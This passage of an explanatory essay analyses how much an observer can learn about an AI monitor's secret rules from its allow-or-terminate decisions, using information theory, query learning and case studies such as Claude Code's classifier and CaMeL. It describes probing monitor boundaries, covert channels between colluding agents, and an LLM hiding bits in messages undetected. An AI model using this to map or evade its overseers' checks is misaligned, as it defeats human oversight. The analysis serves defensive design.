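# How Much Information Can Escape Through an AI Monitor That Can Only Allow or Terminate

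## What an allow-or-terminate monitor is and what it could reveal

An allow-or-terminate monitor is a program that watches another system and can only let it continue or shut it down. Suppose a company asks an AI agent, a language model that can run commands and use other software, to tidy a code repository overnight. Before each command runs, a monitor checks it against instructions that the agent has never seen. If the command fails the check, the monitor ends the agent's process without warning or explanation. By morning, the log shows forty commands that ran and a forty-first, an attempt to delete a shared branch, at which the process ended. Although the company has disclosed nothing about the instructions, anyone with the log has forty examples of what the monitor permits and one of what it does not, and can start to guess how it would treat other commands.

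The Linux operating system contains a simple monitor of this kind. According to the Linux man-pages, in *seccomp(2)*, a program in strict mode may make only four kinds of request to the system (to read, to write, to exit and to return from a signal), and any other request terminates the thread that made it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a similar monitor, but a refusal does not end the run. In its auto mode, a second model, the classifier, reviews shell commands, web requests and other risky actions before they run, and the agent receives any refusal and looks for another way. Anthropic (2026), in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported that three refusals in a row, or twenty in total, did terminate an unattended run. According to Anthropic's current documentation, *permission modes*, an unattended run continues past those thresholds, and in most sessions the refusal names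 the rule that the action matched, so the agent learns much more than it would from a yes or a no.

Anthropic had a practical reason not to end the run at every refusal. In a test on 10,000 real tool calls, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. If each such error ended the run, and errors were independent, a session of 250 checked actions would have about a 63% chance of being ended by mistake.

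### What stopping a program can enforce

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) studies mechanisms that follow a program step by step and terminate it when it is about to break a policy. Such a mechanism sees only the part of a single run that has already happened. From this, Schneider derives three conditions that any policy it can enforce must meet. First, the policy must be a test that each run passes or fails independently of other runs. Second, if a partial run fails, every continuation of it must also fail, because the program might halt at that point. Third, a run that fails must do so after a finite number of steps, or the monitor would never act. Policies that meet these conditions are safety properties, which are rules that some specified bad thing never happens, so a monitor that can only stop a program can enforce only safety properties.

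"Send no message after reading a file" is a safety property, but "every customer who pays eventually gets the service" is not, because at no moment has the seller definitely failed. An allow-or-terminate monitor also cannot enforce some safety properties, such as a rule that nobody may wait more than a set number of seconds for a resource, since terminating a program does not stop the clock.

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, restate the result for language models whose output runs as a program. Their monitor is a function μ that takes a sequence of actions and returns 0 or 1. If *s* is the sequence of actions so far and *a* is the next action, the monitor halts the program before *a* when μ(*sa*) = 1 and allows *a* when μ(*sa*) = 0. They prove that a monitor can stop every forbidden sequence and allow every permitted one if and only if an algorithm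 can decide which finite sequences the policy forbids. A policy that forbids a fixed list of harmful actions meets that condition, provided that the monitor sees every action and can stop it, but a policy that forbids delivering any false sentence of arithmetic does not.

Schneider's result applies directly to leakage because it covers information-flow policies, which limit what people can infer from a system's behaviour. Whether a run reveals a secret depends on how other possible runs would have looked, and the monitor observes only one. A stop-only monitor therefore cannot exactly enforce the rule that no observer may learn the monitor's instructions from its decisions. It can at most enforce a stricter rule that implies this one, at the risk of stopping runs that would have revealed nothing. Schneider also found that letting a monitor notify the program instead of terminating it would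 not allow it to enforce more policies. So the reasons that Claude Code returns to its agent make the product easier to use, but on this analysis they do not extend what it could enforce.

### The wording and the boundary are different secrets

A monitor could reveal its instructions and its decision boundary, both of which are meant to stay secret. The instructions are the text or rules that specify what it should terminate. The decision boundary separates the inputs it allows from those it terminates.

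An observer could learn exactly which runs a monitor allows and still not know how its policy is worded. Schneider writes the policy on files and messages both as a diagram with two states and as a short program with one variable and three commands. Both versions reject exactly the same runs, so no set of decisions could show which one a monitor was using. Instructions in ordinary language can contain even more that an observer can't learn from decisions, such as a project's name or the reason for a rule, if removing it would change no decision.

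Reading a monitor's rules does not tell someone exactly which actions it will allow, at least when a language model interprets them. Anyone can print Claude Code's default rule lists with a single command. Its classifier still let through 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to it. Someone who had read the rules would have had trouble predicting those misses.

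The classifier's two stages receive the same prompt except for the final instruction, which asks for an immediate yes or no in the first stage and for careful reasoning in the second. The first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of overeager ones. With the second stage added, the classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions and missed 17% of overeager ones. Changing one instruction, and giving the model room to reason, greatly shifted the boundary between what was allowed and what was blocked. The rule and the boundary match only in a monitor as simple as Linux's strict mode, where the list of permitted requests is both.

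### What an observer can see

*AgenticOS* (2026) proposes an operating system for AI agents and acknowledges that some unintended channels will survive its controls. It lists the timing of calls, the length of outputs, the choice among acceptable phrasings, and "presence", meaning whether the agent makes a call at all. A monitor that writes no text has no length or phrasing to vary, but it still has timing and presence. Even though its output has only two values, an observer can therefore see at least four things: the decision, its position in the sequence, its delay, and the fact that no termination has happened yet.

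The point at which a monitor terminates an agent can reveal far more than the fact that it did. *Termination-Insensitive Noninterference Leaks More Than Just a Bit* (Askarov, Hunt and colleagues, 2008) gives a program that counts up from zero, prints each number, and enters an endless loop when it reaches a secret number. If the printing stops after 57, the secret is 57. Leading tools for checking information flow accepted this program because nothing in it depends on the secret except whether it hangs, and researchers had often put such a leak at one bit per run. The program leaks the entire secret, though slowly, because it must count up to it. A monitored agent fits the same pattern, with allowed actions in place of printed numbers.

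Askarov and colleagues define an observer's knowledge as the set of secrets still consistent with everything seen so far. Further observations can shrink that set but never enlarge it. Each time the program keeps printing after a number, the observer can rule out one possible secret. Similarly, if a monitor always gives the same answer to the same input, an allowed action rules out every version of the instructions that would have forbidden it.

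Newer work has not closed this gap. *Nonmalleable Progress Leakage* (2025) repeats that termination allows arbitrary leakage, in theory in a single run. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a formal treatment of information flow in AI agents, follows the field's standard practice of using a guarantee that does not cover termination.

Delay can indicate how close an allowed action came to being blocked. Claude Code's classifier runs its slower reasoning stage only on actions that its quick first check flags. On the test figures above, about 8% of harmless actions would pass only after the reasoning stage. An observer who timed the responses could in principle distinguish these actions from those that passed immediately.

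### Who may be watching

The running system learns of each permission by continuing to run. It can count its own steps and, if it has a clock, measure delays. Termination reveals the most about the monitor's boundary, but only observers who outlast the run can learn from it.

Later copies of the same system may be among them, but only if they can read something left by earlier runs, such as a notes file, a half-finished commit, or a log.

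People who read logs are better placed because they can compare many runs. Claude Code lists recently blocked actions for its users, and its maker, Anthropic, also reviews sessions across accounts. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a review of sessions from May and June 2026 that the company's safety pipeline had flagged. The sessions came from accounts that had opted in to data use for training and analysis.

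Training is a less obvious way for information about the monitor's decisions to escape. If developers train a model on records of monitored runs, training can steer the model away from whatever the monitor terminated. The new model may then act on the boundary between what the monitor allows and what it terminates, even though no copy of the model has read a log. An opt-in that covers both training and analysis makes the same records available for both.

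### Lampson's customer, service and bill

The underlying problem predates AI agents. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who runs someone else's program, the service, on confidential data. Even if the customer locks the service out of every file it does not need, the service may still pass the data to the program's owner. It could store the data until the owner next calls it, or write the data to a file that the owner can open.

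It could also encode them in the bill. The customer cannot suppress the bill, because the owner must receive it. Restricting the bill's form cuts what it can carry to "a few bits or tens of bits", Lampson wrote, but getting to zero takes much stronger measures. Similarly, a monitor must give a decision for the arrangement to work, so an operator can limit the information in that decision but cannot remove the decision itself. A single yes or no carries about as little information as a decision can.

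Lampson required that a confined program keep no memory between calls, and the same condition stops later copies from learning. His note separates legitimate channels, such as the bill, from covert ones, which nobody intended to carry information at all, such as a program's effect on the machine's load. Blocking every covert channel may take a lot of resources. Lampson suggested a less demanding alternative for customers who can accept some leakage, which is to limit how much the channels can carry.

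Later usage distinguishes covert channels from side channels by whether anyone is trying to send information. NIST, the US standards agency, defines a *covert channel* in its glossary as requiring "two cooperating entities" that pass information against the system's policy. In a side channel, nobody cooperates. Under NIST's entry for *side channel*, an attacker infers a secret from such things as execution time or power consumption. Stephen Chong of Harvard, in lecture slides, describes the side-channel adversary as passive, only observing. NIST's definition of a side channel fits a monitor's delay better than its decision, since the monitor's purpose is to decide. In a broader sense, a side channel is any unintended signal from which an observer infers a secret that nobody is trying to send, which includes both the delay and the decision.

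The leak is a side channel when the monitor follows its instructions faithfully and an observer draws conclusions from its decisions. It becomes a covert channel when someone uses those decisions to send a message. For example, a compromised monitor could choose when to terminate, or an agent could provoke a termination for a partner to see in the log.

Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages*, built a deliberate sender of this sort that communicated through text. A small language model read synthetic incident records and wrote messages that told a receiver where to route each one. It drew 16 ordinary candidate messages and sent the first that encoded a private bit from the record. A decoder recovered the bit in all 8,192 test rounds, and routing accuracy was 98.60%, only slightly below the 98.90% of an honest sender. General-purpose detectors that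 looked at the structure, characters and predictability of the messages did no better than chance. A sender working through an allow-or-terminate monitor would have much less room to encode information than one writing free text, because it could choose only when to stop.

### Bits, entropy, mutual information and capacity

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. One toss of a fair coin yields one bit. A biased coin yields less on average, because its result is easier to guess. An outcome of probability *p* carries log₂(1/*p*) bits, and the coin's entropy is the average over its two outcomes:

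H(*p*) = *p* log₂(1/*p*) + (1 − *p*) log₂(1/(1 − *p*))

For a fair coin, this gives 1 bit. For a coin that lands tails once in a hundred tosses, tails carries 6.64 bits and heads about 0.014, so the average is only 0.081. Likewise, if a monitor terminates one query in a hundred, each termination carries a lot of information and each permission carries almost none.

Mutual information measures leakage as the average reduction in an observer's uncertainty about the secret after seeing the outcome. Entropy alone does not measure leakage, because the outcome can be unpredictable yet unrelated to the secret. Suppose a monitor holds one of two sets of instructions, A or B, and an observer thinks them equally likely, and so has one bit of uncertainty about which it holds. If the monitor terminates a certain query at random one time in three under either set, the observer learns nothing from the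 decision, and the mutual information is zero.

Now suppose that the monitor never terminates under A and terminates two times in three under B. The overall termination rate is still one in three, but a termination now proves B. If the monitor allows, which happens two times in three, the probability of A rises to three in four, leaving 0.811 bits of uncertainty. The average uncertainty over both outcomes is 0.541 bits, so the mutual information is 0.459 bits. Pandey and colleagues give the same figure for the maximum leak in one round when the secret is a fair bit and the two messages have probabilities of two thirds and one third. An auditor who checks only the overall termination rate cannot tell the harmless arrangement from the leaky one.

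Capacity is the highest rate at which a channel can carry information reliably, whatever pattern the sender chooses. A person who lays coins heads up or tails up for a friend to read can pass one bit per coin. If a passer-by turns over one coin in ten at random, the capacity falls to 1 − H(1/10), or about 0.53 bits per coin. The sender can still get the message through by using more coins to add enough redundancy to correct the errors. At one coin a minute, this capacity is less than a hundredth of a bit per second, the unit used in official rate limits on covert channels. Unlike a row of coins, a monitor's sequence of decisions ends at the first termination, so a bound on what a whole run can leak has to be calculated separately.

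## Counting arguments: the most that a run of decisions can carry

A transcript is the full sequence of decisions from a run. The number of different transcripts an observer could see limits how much information the whole run can leak. If only eight transcripts are possible, seeing one yields at most three bits on average.

Let *S* be the secret, *T* the transcript and *M* the number of possible transcripts. Then:

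leakage = H(*T*) − H(*T* | *S*) ≤ H(*T*) ≤ log₂ *M*

Here H(*T* | *S*) is the uncertainty about the transcript that remains once the secret is known. The equality holds because mutual information is symmetric, so seeing the transcript reduces uncertainty about the secret by as much as knowing the secret reduces uncertainty about the transcript. Since H(*T* | *S*) is never negative, dropping it cannot lower the result. The remaining term, H(*T*), is at most log₂ *M*, which it reaches when all *M* transcripts are equally likely.

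The secret can be the wording of the instructions, the decision boundary, both, or a message that a compromised monitor is trying to send. The ceiling also holds if the monitor sometimes answers the same input differently, as a monitor built on a language model may. This randomness makes H(*T* | *S*) positive, so the leakage falls below H(*T*).

If the operator restarts the system after every termination, *n* decisions can produce 2ⁿ transcripts, so they can carry at most *n* bits. Lowering that limit requires making some of those transcripts impossible.

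### Adaptive questions

An observer may choose each query after seeing the earlier decisions. Boreale and Pampaloni, in *Quantitative Information Flow Under Generic Leakage Functions and Adaptive Adversaries*, represent such a plan as a tree in which each node is a query and each branch is an answer that leads to the next query. Once the observer has chosen a tree, the answers determine the queries, so recording the queries as well doesn't increase the number of possible transcripts or raise the ceiling.

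Adaptive questions can, however, bring an observer closer to the ceiling. Suppose the secret is a whole number from 1 to 1,024 and each query asks whether it exceeds some value. An observer who chooses each question to halve the remaining range can identify the number in ten questions, learning ten bits. If the ten questions are fixed in advance, they split the range into at most eleven intervals, so the observer learns at most 3.46 bits.

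Boreale and Pampaloni proved that the advantage disappears when the number of queries is unlimited, so the maximum leakage over all plans is the same for both kinds of observer. A fixed list of queries may have to be longer than an adaptive plan, by a factor of at most the number of different queries available. Their proof assumes that each answer depends only on the secret and the current query. This doesn't hold for a monitor that shuts down for good, but the transcript count doesn't rely on that assumption.

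### Capping the number of terminations

Suppose a monitor stops for good at its first termination. After up to *n* decisions, an observer has seen either *n* permissions or a termination at one of the positions from 1 to *n*. There are therefore *n* + 1 possible transcripts, so the run can carry at most log₂(*n* + 1) bits. This limit is about 10 bits for 1,000 decisions and 20 bits for a million, and it rises by about one bit each time the number of decisions doubles.

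In *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow*, Smith (2009) draws the same contrast between guessing a password and searching for a number. A wrong guess at a password rules out only one possibility, so *k* guesses divide the possible passwords into only *k* + 1 groups, whereas *k* steps of a binary search can divide the possible numbers into 2ᵏ. If the observer can make no more queries after the first termination, *k* queries can likewise distinguish at most *k* + 1 groups, however well they are chosen.

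An operator may want to allow more than one termination before retiring the monitor or replacing its secret. With a termination cap of *k*, a transcript is a string of *n* decisions containing at most *k* terminations. If the *k*th arrives early, the rest of the string can be filled with permissions, since the observer sees nothing more. The number of ways to place exactly *i* terminations among *n* positions is the binomial coefficient C(*n*, *i*), so the ceiling is:

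log₂ [ C(*n*, 0) + C(*n*, 1) + … + C(*n*, *k*) ]

| Decisions | Stop at first termination | Cap of 10 terminations | No cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.7 bits | 44 bits | 100 bits |
| 1,000 | 10 bits | 78 bits | 1,000 bits |
| 1,000,000 | 20 bits | 178 bits | 1,000,000 bits |

A quick estimate that always errs on the high side is *k* log₂(*n* + 1), which gives about 100 bits for *n* = 1,000 decisions and a cap of *k* = 10. Claude Code's earlier limit of twenty refusals in an unattended run would have set a ceiling of about 97 bits over 250 checked actions, if the agent had seen only the bare decisions.

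The formula comes from statistics, where it solves a similar problem. Analysts often set aside part of their data, the holdout set, to check whether a finding is real. If they consult it repeatedly and adjust their analysis each time, they start to fit its accidents. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) proposes an algorithm, SparseValidate, that answers yes-or-no questions about the holdout set until it has given a fixed number of answers or reported a fixed number of failures. The proof counts the possible strings of answers just as above. (The printed sum uses *i* where strings of length *i* − 1 call for *i* − 1, which makes the bound slightly looser but does not invalidate it.)

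That proof also shows that choosing a question after seeing earlier answers can multiply the risk of failure by at most the number of possible transcripts of those answers. Suppose any question fixed in advance has at most a one-in-a-million chance of failing on fresh data. If there are 1,000 possible transcripts, a question chosen after seeing the answers has at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing.

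### Why "one bit per run" fails

The belief that termination leaks at most one bit per run came from definitions that treated a program as a batch job, in which the observer sees only the final state. A batch job that hangs when the secret is zero and otherwise finishes reveals only whether the secret is zero. Askarov and colleagues found that researchers had carried this belief over to languages whose programs print as they run. Such a program can hang after any printed line, so each line adds another possible transcript.

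They defined the guarantee that the checking tools actually provided. Under this guarantee, an observer may learn something from the fact that a new output appeared, but nothing from its content. They then proved that no program with this guarantee can be much worse than the counting program described earlier, which hangs when it reaches the secret.

The proof uses a tree. Its root represents an observer who has seen nothing, and each later node represents a possible sequence of observations, labelled with the set of secrets still consistent with it. Because the program is deterministic, each secret leads down only one branch, so the sets on sibling branches never overlap. Under the guarantee, a node can have at most two branches, because the program either prints the one output possible at that point or hangs, which ends the run. The tree is therefore a single trunk with at most one leaf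 splitting off at each step, and an observer who watches for *t* steps ends at one of at most *t* + 1 leaves.

Revealing every possible *N*-bit secret with certainty requires the tree to have a separate leaf for each of the 2ᴺ secrets, so *t* must be at least 2ᴺ − 1. A program that prints the bits of its secret violates the guarantee but needs only *N* steps, because its tree can split in two at every output.

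Askarov and colleagues also considered an observer who watches for *t* steps and then guesses the secret without being certain of it. If all *N*-bit secrets are equally likely, the best guess succeeds with probability at most (*t* + 1)/2ᴺ. A blind guess succeeds with probability 1/2ᴺ, so watching raises the probability of success by at most *t*/2ᴺ. For a 128-bit key and a million steps, the increase is at most about 3 in 10³³.

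Shorter secrets are much less safe. The researchers wrote a version of the counting program in FlowCaml, a language that checks information flow. To speed it up, they replaced printing with writes to shared memory, which a second process monitored until the value stopped changing. On a 3 GHz machine, the program leaked a 32-bit secret in under six seconds. They estimated that leaking the 50 bits of a typical credit card number would take about 18.5 days. Each extra bit doubles the time, so leaking a 128-bit key this way would take far too long to be practical.

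A monitor's instructions may be closer to a short secret than a long one. If an observer knows that an operator chose one of 1,000 published policies, identifying the policy takes only about 10 bits of information, however many pages each policy fills. In principle, the observer could identify it from up to 999 decisions, each testing for a different policy, even if the first termination ended the run.

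How the program stops also makes little difference. Replacing the endless loop with a crash leaked the same information, so Askarov and colleagues concluded that termination is not just a special case of a timing channel. An observer of a hanging program must decide when to give up waiting, but a log entry recording a shutdown removes that difficulty.

### Average leakage and the chance of a correct guess

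Mutual information is an average, so it can make a dangerous leak look small. Smith demonstrated this with two programs, described here for a secret of 64 random bits. One prints the entire secret if it is a multiple of eight and otherwise prints 1. The other always prints the last nine bits. The first program reveals the whole secret one time in eight, while the second leaves an observer with one chance in 2⁵⁵ of guessing it. Yet by mutual information the first leaks only about 8.2 bits, slightly less than the second's 9.

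Smith proposed measuring the risk directly. The vulnerability of a secret is the probability p that an observer's best single guess is correct. Min-entropy is log₂(1/p), and min-entropy leakage is how much min-entropy falls once the observer sees the output. By this measure, the first program leaks about 61 bits and the second still leaks 9.

Smith proved that when a program is deterministic and all secrets are equally likely, its min-entropy leakage is exactly log₂ of the number of possible outputs. The leakage also equals the program's channel capacity in this case, though he did not know the significance of this. A password checker has two possible outputs, so a single check leaks one bit and doubles the chance of guessing the password. If the password has 32 random bits, that chance rises only from 1 in 2³² to 1 in 2³¹.

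Counting transcripts therefore limits both average leakage and the risk of a correct guess. Smith's formulas imply that a run with *M* possible transcripts can multiply the chance of a correct guess by at most *M*, even if the monitor behaves randomly and some secrets are likelier than others. A run of up to 1,000 decisions that stops at the first termination has 1,001 possible transcripts, so the factor is at most 1,001. An increase of that size hardly matters for a random key, but an observer who starts with a 1 in 500 chance of guessing the instructions could end up certain of them.

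The limit is an average over transcripts, so a single transcript can reveal more. If only one version of the instructions forbids a certain query, a termination at that query immediately identifies that version, however many bits it took to specify. Such a result would be rare, but the limit does not rule it out for any particular operator.

### Runs with few terminations

A run reaches the ceiling only if all its possible transcripts are equally likely. In ordinary use most actions are harmless, so long runs of permissions are much more common than other transcripts. If 0.1% of decisions are terminations, the average decision carries at most H(0.001), or about 0.011 bits. A monitor that stops at the first termination would then make about 632 decisions on average in a run limited to 1,000, and the run could leak about 7.2 bits on average, compared with a ceiling of 10.

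An observer who chooses the queries can change that rate. A query that seems equally likely to pass or fail yields a full bit. But if the first termination ends the run, an observer who asks only such queries gets an average of two decisions, or about two bits. To reach the 10-bit ceiling, the risk of termination would have to start at 1 in 1,001 and rise with each query to 1 in 2 at the thousandth. The counting program follows this pattern when all its possible secrets are equally likely, because each number that passes leaves one fewer candidate.

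### What each receiver learns

At a 0.1% risk of termination, each permission carries 0.0014 bits, so a system that survives 1,000 decisions has learned about 1.4 bits. The system had a 37% chance of surviving that long. If the monitor is consistent and every version of its secret was equally likely at the start, the system can now rule out 63% of those versions.

A termination at the same rate carries about 10 bits, roughly seven times as much as those 1,000 permissions combined. But the terminated copy cannot pass on any of this information unless a log, a memory file or another copy of the system persists.

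For someone who reads the logs, the bits add up across runs. Suppose 100 copies of a monitor run with the same instructions, each for up to 1,000 decisions, and each stops at its first termination. Together they have 1,001¹⁰⁰ possible transcripts, which can carry at most about 997 bits. That is almost as much as the 1,000 bits a single monitor with no termination cap could reveal in 1,000 decisions. A cap therefore limits leakage to a log reader only if it applies to the total number of terminations across all the copies whose logs that person can see.

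In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, receives a reward, and changes so that well-rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. If the reward is only a yes or a no, each attempt, or episode, supplies at most one bit of information. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) points out that an episode can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens (the word fragments a model produces) and still supply only that one bit.

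Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) applies this count to real training runs. The company trained a model on about 10,000 mathematics problems, with 32 attempts at each. At one bit per attempt, the model could absorb at most 320,000 bits. The company also trained a small add-on to the model, with about 3 million adjustable numbers, and found that it learned as well as the full model. The company had expected this from the count, because the add-on could store more than 320,000 bits. It calculated the same limit for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model trained on 5.3 million episodes, as 5.3 million bits.

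Instructions of 2,000 characters occupy 16,000 bits at eight bits per character, so a ceiling of 320,000 bits does not rule out leaking all of them. The frequency of terminations matters more. If the monitor terminated one episode in a thousand and the reward depended on nothing else, the ceiling for 320,000 episodes would fall to about 3,650 bits. The training method would reduce the leakage further. Thinking Machines subtracted the average reward for each group of 32 attempts, so a group in which every attempt earned the same reward contributed nothing to training. With terminations that rare, about 97% of groups would contain none.

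The limit of one bit per episode holds only if training uses nothing from the monitor except the reward. When a monitor cuts an episode short, the record also shows where it ended. If a full episode has *n* actions, a developer who trains on the shortened records gives the model up to log₂(*n* + 1) bits per episode, or about 10 bits when *n* is 1,000.

### Termination in current work on AI agents

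*AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) presents the LLMbda calculus, a small programming language for agents, with machine-checked proofs about how information flows through them. The calculus still allows termination leaks, the subject of the 2008 paper that Sands co-wrote. A secret may affect whether a run finishes, but nothing else an observer can see.

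Garby and colleagues also bound the size of this exception. If two runs differ only in their secrets, the distance between their distributions of visible results, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most the average of their probabilities of never finishing. If those probabilities are 2% and 4%, the distance is at most 0.03. For agents that always finish, the exception disappears. The bound covers a single run, and repetition can make a small difference easy to detect.

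Garby and colleagues identified a weakness in CaMeL, a leading defence for AI agents: it can leak a secret through repeated attempts. CaMeL has a trusted model write code, then runs it in an interpreter that tracks where each piece of data came from and blocks forbidden uses. CaMeL does not track the ordinary retry loop around the interpreter. Each attempt reveals one bit, whether the policy blocked it, and that bit can depend on a secret. Because the loop allows repeated attempts, a program that adapts them can extract the whole secret one bit at a time. CaMeL's policy check works like an allow-or-terminate monitor with no termination cap.

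Their own agent runs the retry loop inside the tracked language. It practises on an artificial copy of its environment until its code works, and only then runs that code on real data, so the failed attempts reveal nothing about the real data. They also use transcript counting when an agent must act on an untrusted email. The agent can reduce the email to one of *n* fixed categories, so whoever wrote it can influence the next step by at most log₂ *n* bits.

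*Nonmalleable Progress Leakage* instead distinguishes acceptable termination leaks from dangerous ones. Its example is a phone app that shows nearby attractions and is supposed to reveal only the user's region to a server. The app might hang because the user is somewhere with a poor signal, which reveals a little about the location. Code supplied by the app's maker might also hang on purpose at certain locations to reveal them. The strictest guarantee rules out both leaks, but it restricts even simple loops so severely that many tools enforce only the weaker one, which permits both. The paper's method lets a programmer permit particular leaks, as long as an attacker cannot control them.

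The paper criticizes an earlier approach that measured such leaks in bits, arguing that measurements for the parts of a program do not combine into one for the whole. Smith raised a similar concern. By his measure, asking whether a password is *g* and asking whether it is at most *g* each leak one bit, yet a long series of the second kind of question reveals far more than a long series of the first. Upper bounds from counting transcripts do combine. Two runs with *M* possible transcripts each have at most *M*² together, so their bounds in bits add. The total is never below the actual leak, though it may be far above it.

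### Run time on secure processors

Designers of secure processors use the same count to limit what a program's run time can reveal. These processors work on a user's encrypted data inside a chip that outsiders cannot open, but outsiders can watch the chip's traffic to memory. A technique called oblivious RAM hides which addresses the program uses, but not how long it runs. Fletcher, Ren and colleagues proposed accepting some leakage to make these processors faster in *Suppressing the Oblivious RAM Timing Channel*.

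Haider, Khan and van Dijk (2017) showed in *Revisiting Definitional Foundations of Oblivious RAM for Secure Processor Implementations* that if every program finishes within *L* memory accesses, the stopping time can reveal at most log₂ *L* bits per run, because there are at most *L* possible stopping points. They judged that *L* = 2⁶² would cover any program, which gives a limit of 62 bits, little compared with an input of several kilobytes. Rounding each run up to the next multiple of 2³⁰ accesses leaves 2³² possible stopping points and cuts the limit to 32 bits.

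Rounding would have a similar effect on a monitor. If it could terminate only after every hundredth decision, a run of 1,000 decisions would have 11 possible transcripts instead of 1,001, and the ceiling would fall from 10 bits to about 3.5. But a forbidden action could run, along with up to 99 other actions, before the monitor stopped the system.

Hiding one signal can also move its information into another. A processor can hide when its program needs memory by accessing memory at fixed intervals, using dummy accesses when the program needs none. This changes the total run time, so information that leaked through the access times now leaks through the termination time. Because fixed intervals slow programs down, designers may let the processor choose a new access rate at the start of each of a limited number of periods. With four rates and 62 periods, there are 4⁶² possible schedules, so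 the schedule can reveal up to 124 bits. The stopping time can reveal up to 62 more.

Haider and colleagues constructed an extreme case to expose a flaw in the standard definition of oblivious RAM, which compares only runs of equal length. Their program reads the complete record of its memory accesses as a single number and keeps running until its total number of accesses equals that number. Different records always give different lengths, so the definition never compares them and the program counts as secure, even though anyone who measures its run time can recover the full record.

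A transcript count is therefore valid only if it includes everything the observer can see. Suppose a monitor stops for good at its first termination but takes visibly longer to grant some permissions than others, as a two-stage classifier like Claude Code's might. If each permission can be fast or slow, 1,000 decisions have about 2¹⁰⁰¹ possible transcripts instead of 1,001, and the ceiling rises from 10 bits to 1,001.

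## Learning theory: how many decisions reveal the boundary or the instructions

Counting transcripts gives the most information a run of decisions can leak, but not how many decisions an observer needs to find a particular secret. That number depends largely on the shape of the boundary, and it is known exactly for the simplest shape, a single threshold.

### A hidden spending limit

Suppose a monitor terminates an agent that tries to pay more than a secret limit, a whole number of dollars from 0 to 999. If the operator restarts the agent after every termination, an observer who chooses the payments can find the limit by binary search. The first payment is $500, and each decision halves the remaining range, so ten payments are always enough.

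If the operator tolerates only one termination, halving is too risky, because a termination at $500 would end the search with 500 limits still possible. The only plan certain to succeed is to pay $1, then $2, and so on, which takes 999 payments in the worst case. The worst case falls to 45 payments if the operator tolerates two terminations, and to 19 if it tolerates three.

This is the egg-drop puzzle. Someone with a few identical eggs has to find the highest floor of a building from which an egg survives a fall. An egg that survives can go again, so only breakages use up the supply. Here each payment is a floor and each tolerated termination is an egg. Papadopoulos (2026), in *An O(log N) Time Algorithm for the Generalized Egg Dropping Problem*, gives the standard solution: with *N* floors and *K* eggs, the number of drops needed is the smallest *T* for which

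C(*T*, 1) + C(*T*, 2) + … + C(*T*, *K*) ≥ *N*

For 1,000 possible limits, *N* is 999, because only the payments from $1 to $999 are worth testing.

| Termination cap | Queries for 1,000 limits | Queries for 1,000,000 limits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 999 | 999,999 |
| 2 | 45 | 1,414 |
| 3 | 19 | 182 |
| 5 | 11 | 43 |
| 10 | 10 | 21 |
| None | 10 | 20 |

With a cap of two terminations, the best first payment is $45. If the monitor terminates the agent, the limit is between $0 and $44, and the observer can find it with at most 44 more payments, increasing by a dollar each time. If the monitor allows the payment, the next one is $44 higher, then $43 higher, and so on. The steps shrink because each allowed payment uses up a query, leaving fewer for the dollar-by-dollar search that would follow a termination.

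No plan can do better, because the observer needs a different transcript for each possible limit. With 44 queries and a cap of two, there are only 991 possible transcripts, so at least two of the 1,000 limits would share one. With 45 queries, there are 1,036. An observer can therefore reach the ceiling set by the transcript count, at least for a threshold.

All the searches in the first column extract the same ten bits, and the cap only changes how many queries they take. Papadopoulos proved that, whenever the cap makes a difference, *T* lies within *K* of the *K*th root of *N* × *K*!. The number of queries therefore grows as the square root of the number of limits with a cap of two, and as the cube root with a cap of three. With a cap of five, an observer could find one of a billion limits in 166 queries, compared with 30 for binary search. Raising the cap from one to five thus turns a serious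 obstacle to finding a threshold into a minor one.

### Version spaces and secret phrases

*Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) studies learners who choose their own questions about an unknown set. In a membership query, the learner submits an item and learns whether it belongs to the set. Every query to an allow-or-terminate monitor is a membership query about the set of inputs the monitor terminates.

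The version space is the set of rules consistent with every decision so far. It is the same idea as the set of remaining secrets that Askarov and colleagues used to define an observer's knowledge. The observer learns nothing from submitting an input if all the rules in the version space agree about it. The most useful query splits the version space in half, so finding one of *K* rules takes at least log₂ *K* queries in the worst case. For a threshold, a query that halves the version space always exists.

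For some rules, no such query exists. Suppose a monitor terminates an agent only if the agent submits one secret phrase, a string of *N* bits. As with the passwords that Smith considered, a wrong guess rules out only itself. Angluin proved that an observer needs 2ᴺ − 1 queries in the worst case to be certain of the phrase. The proof imagines an opponent who delays choosing the phrase, allows every query, and crosses each queried phrase off a list. The answers are consistent with every phrase still on the list, and each query removes at most one, so the observer cannot be certain until only one is left.

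A 20-bit phrase can therefore take 1,048,575 queries to find, while a threshold with the same number of possible positions takes 20. Capping terminations doesn't protect the phrase any further, because the first termination reveals it. But a cap of one termination makes a threshold as hard to find as a phrase. With 1,000 candidates, either can take 999 queries.

Many realistic rules combine several conditions, such as "terminate if the action deletes files and touches the production server, or if it sends data outside the company". Angluin showed that the number of queries needed to learn such rules depends heavily on whether the learner can get examples of its own mistakes. In her model, the learner can ask about individual inputs and can also propose a complete rule. It then receives either confirmation or a counterexample, which is an input that the proposed rule misclassifies. Starting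 from a counterexample, the learner can remove conditions one at a time to find which ones matter.

A learner can identify a rule with 16 such combinations drawn from 30 yes-or-no conditions using at most 480 membership queries and 17 proposals, if it receives a counterexample to each wrong proposal. Without counterexamples, some rules of this size take at least 32,767 queries. An allow-or-terminate monitor gives no feedback on proposed rules, but a log of its past decisions can partly replace that feedback. Angluin proved that a learner can instead test its proposals against random labelled examples if it accepts a small risk of ending with a slightly wrong rule. Old termination records can therefore be much more useful to an observer than the same number of fresh guesses.

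### Boundaries in many dimensions

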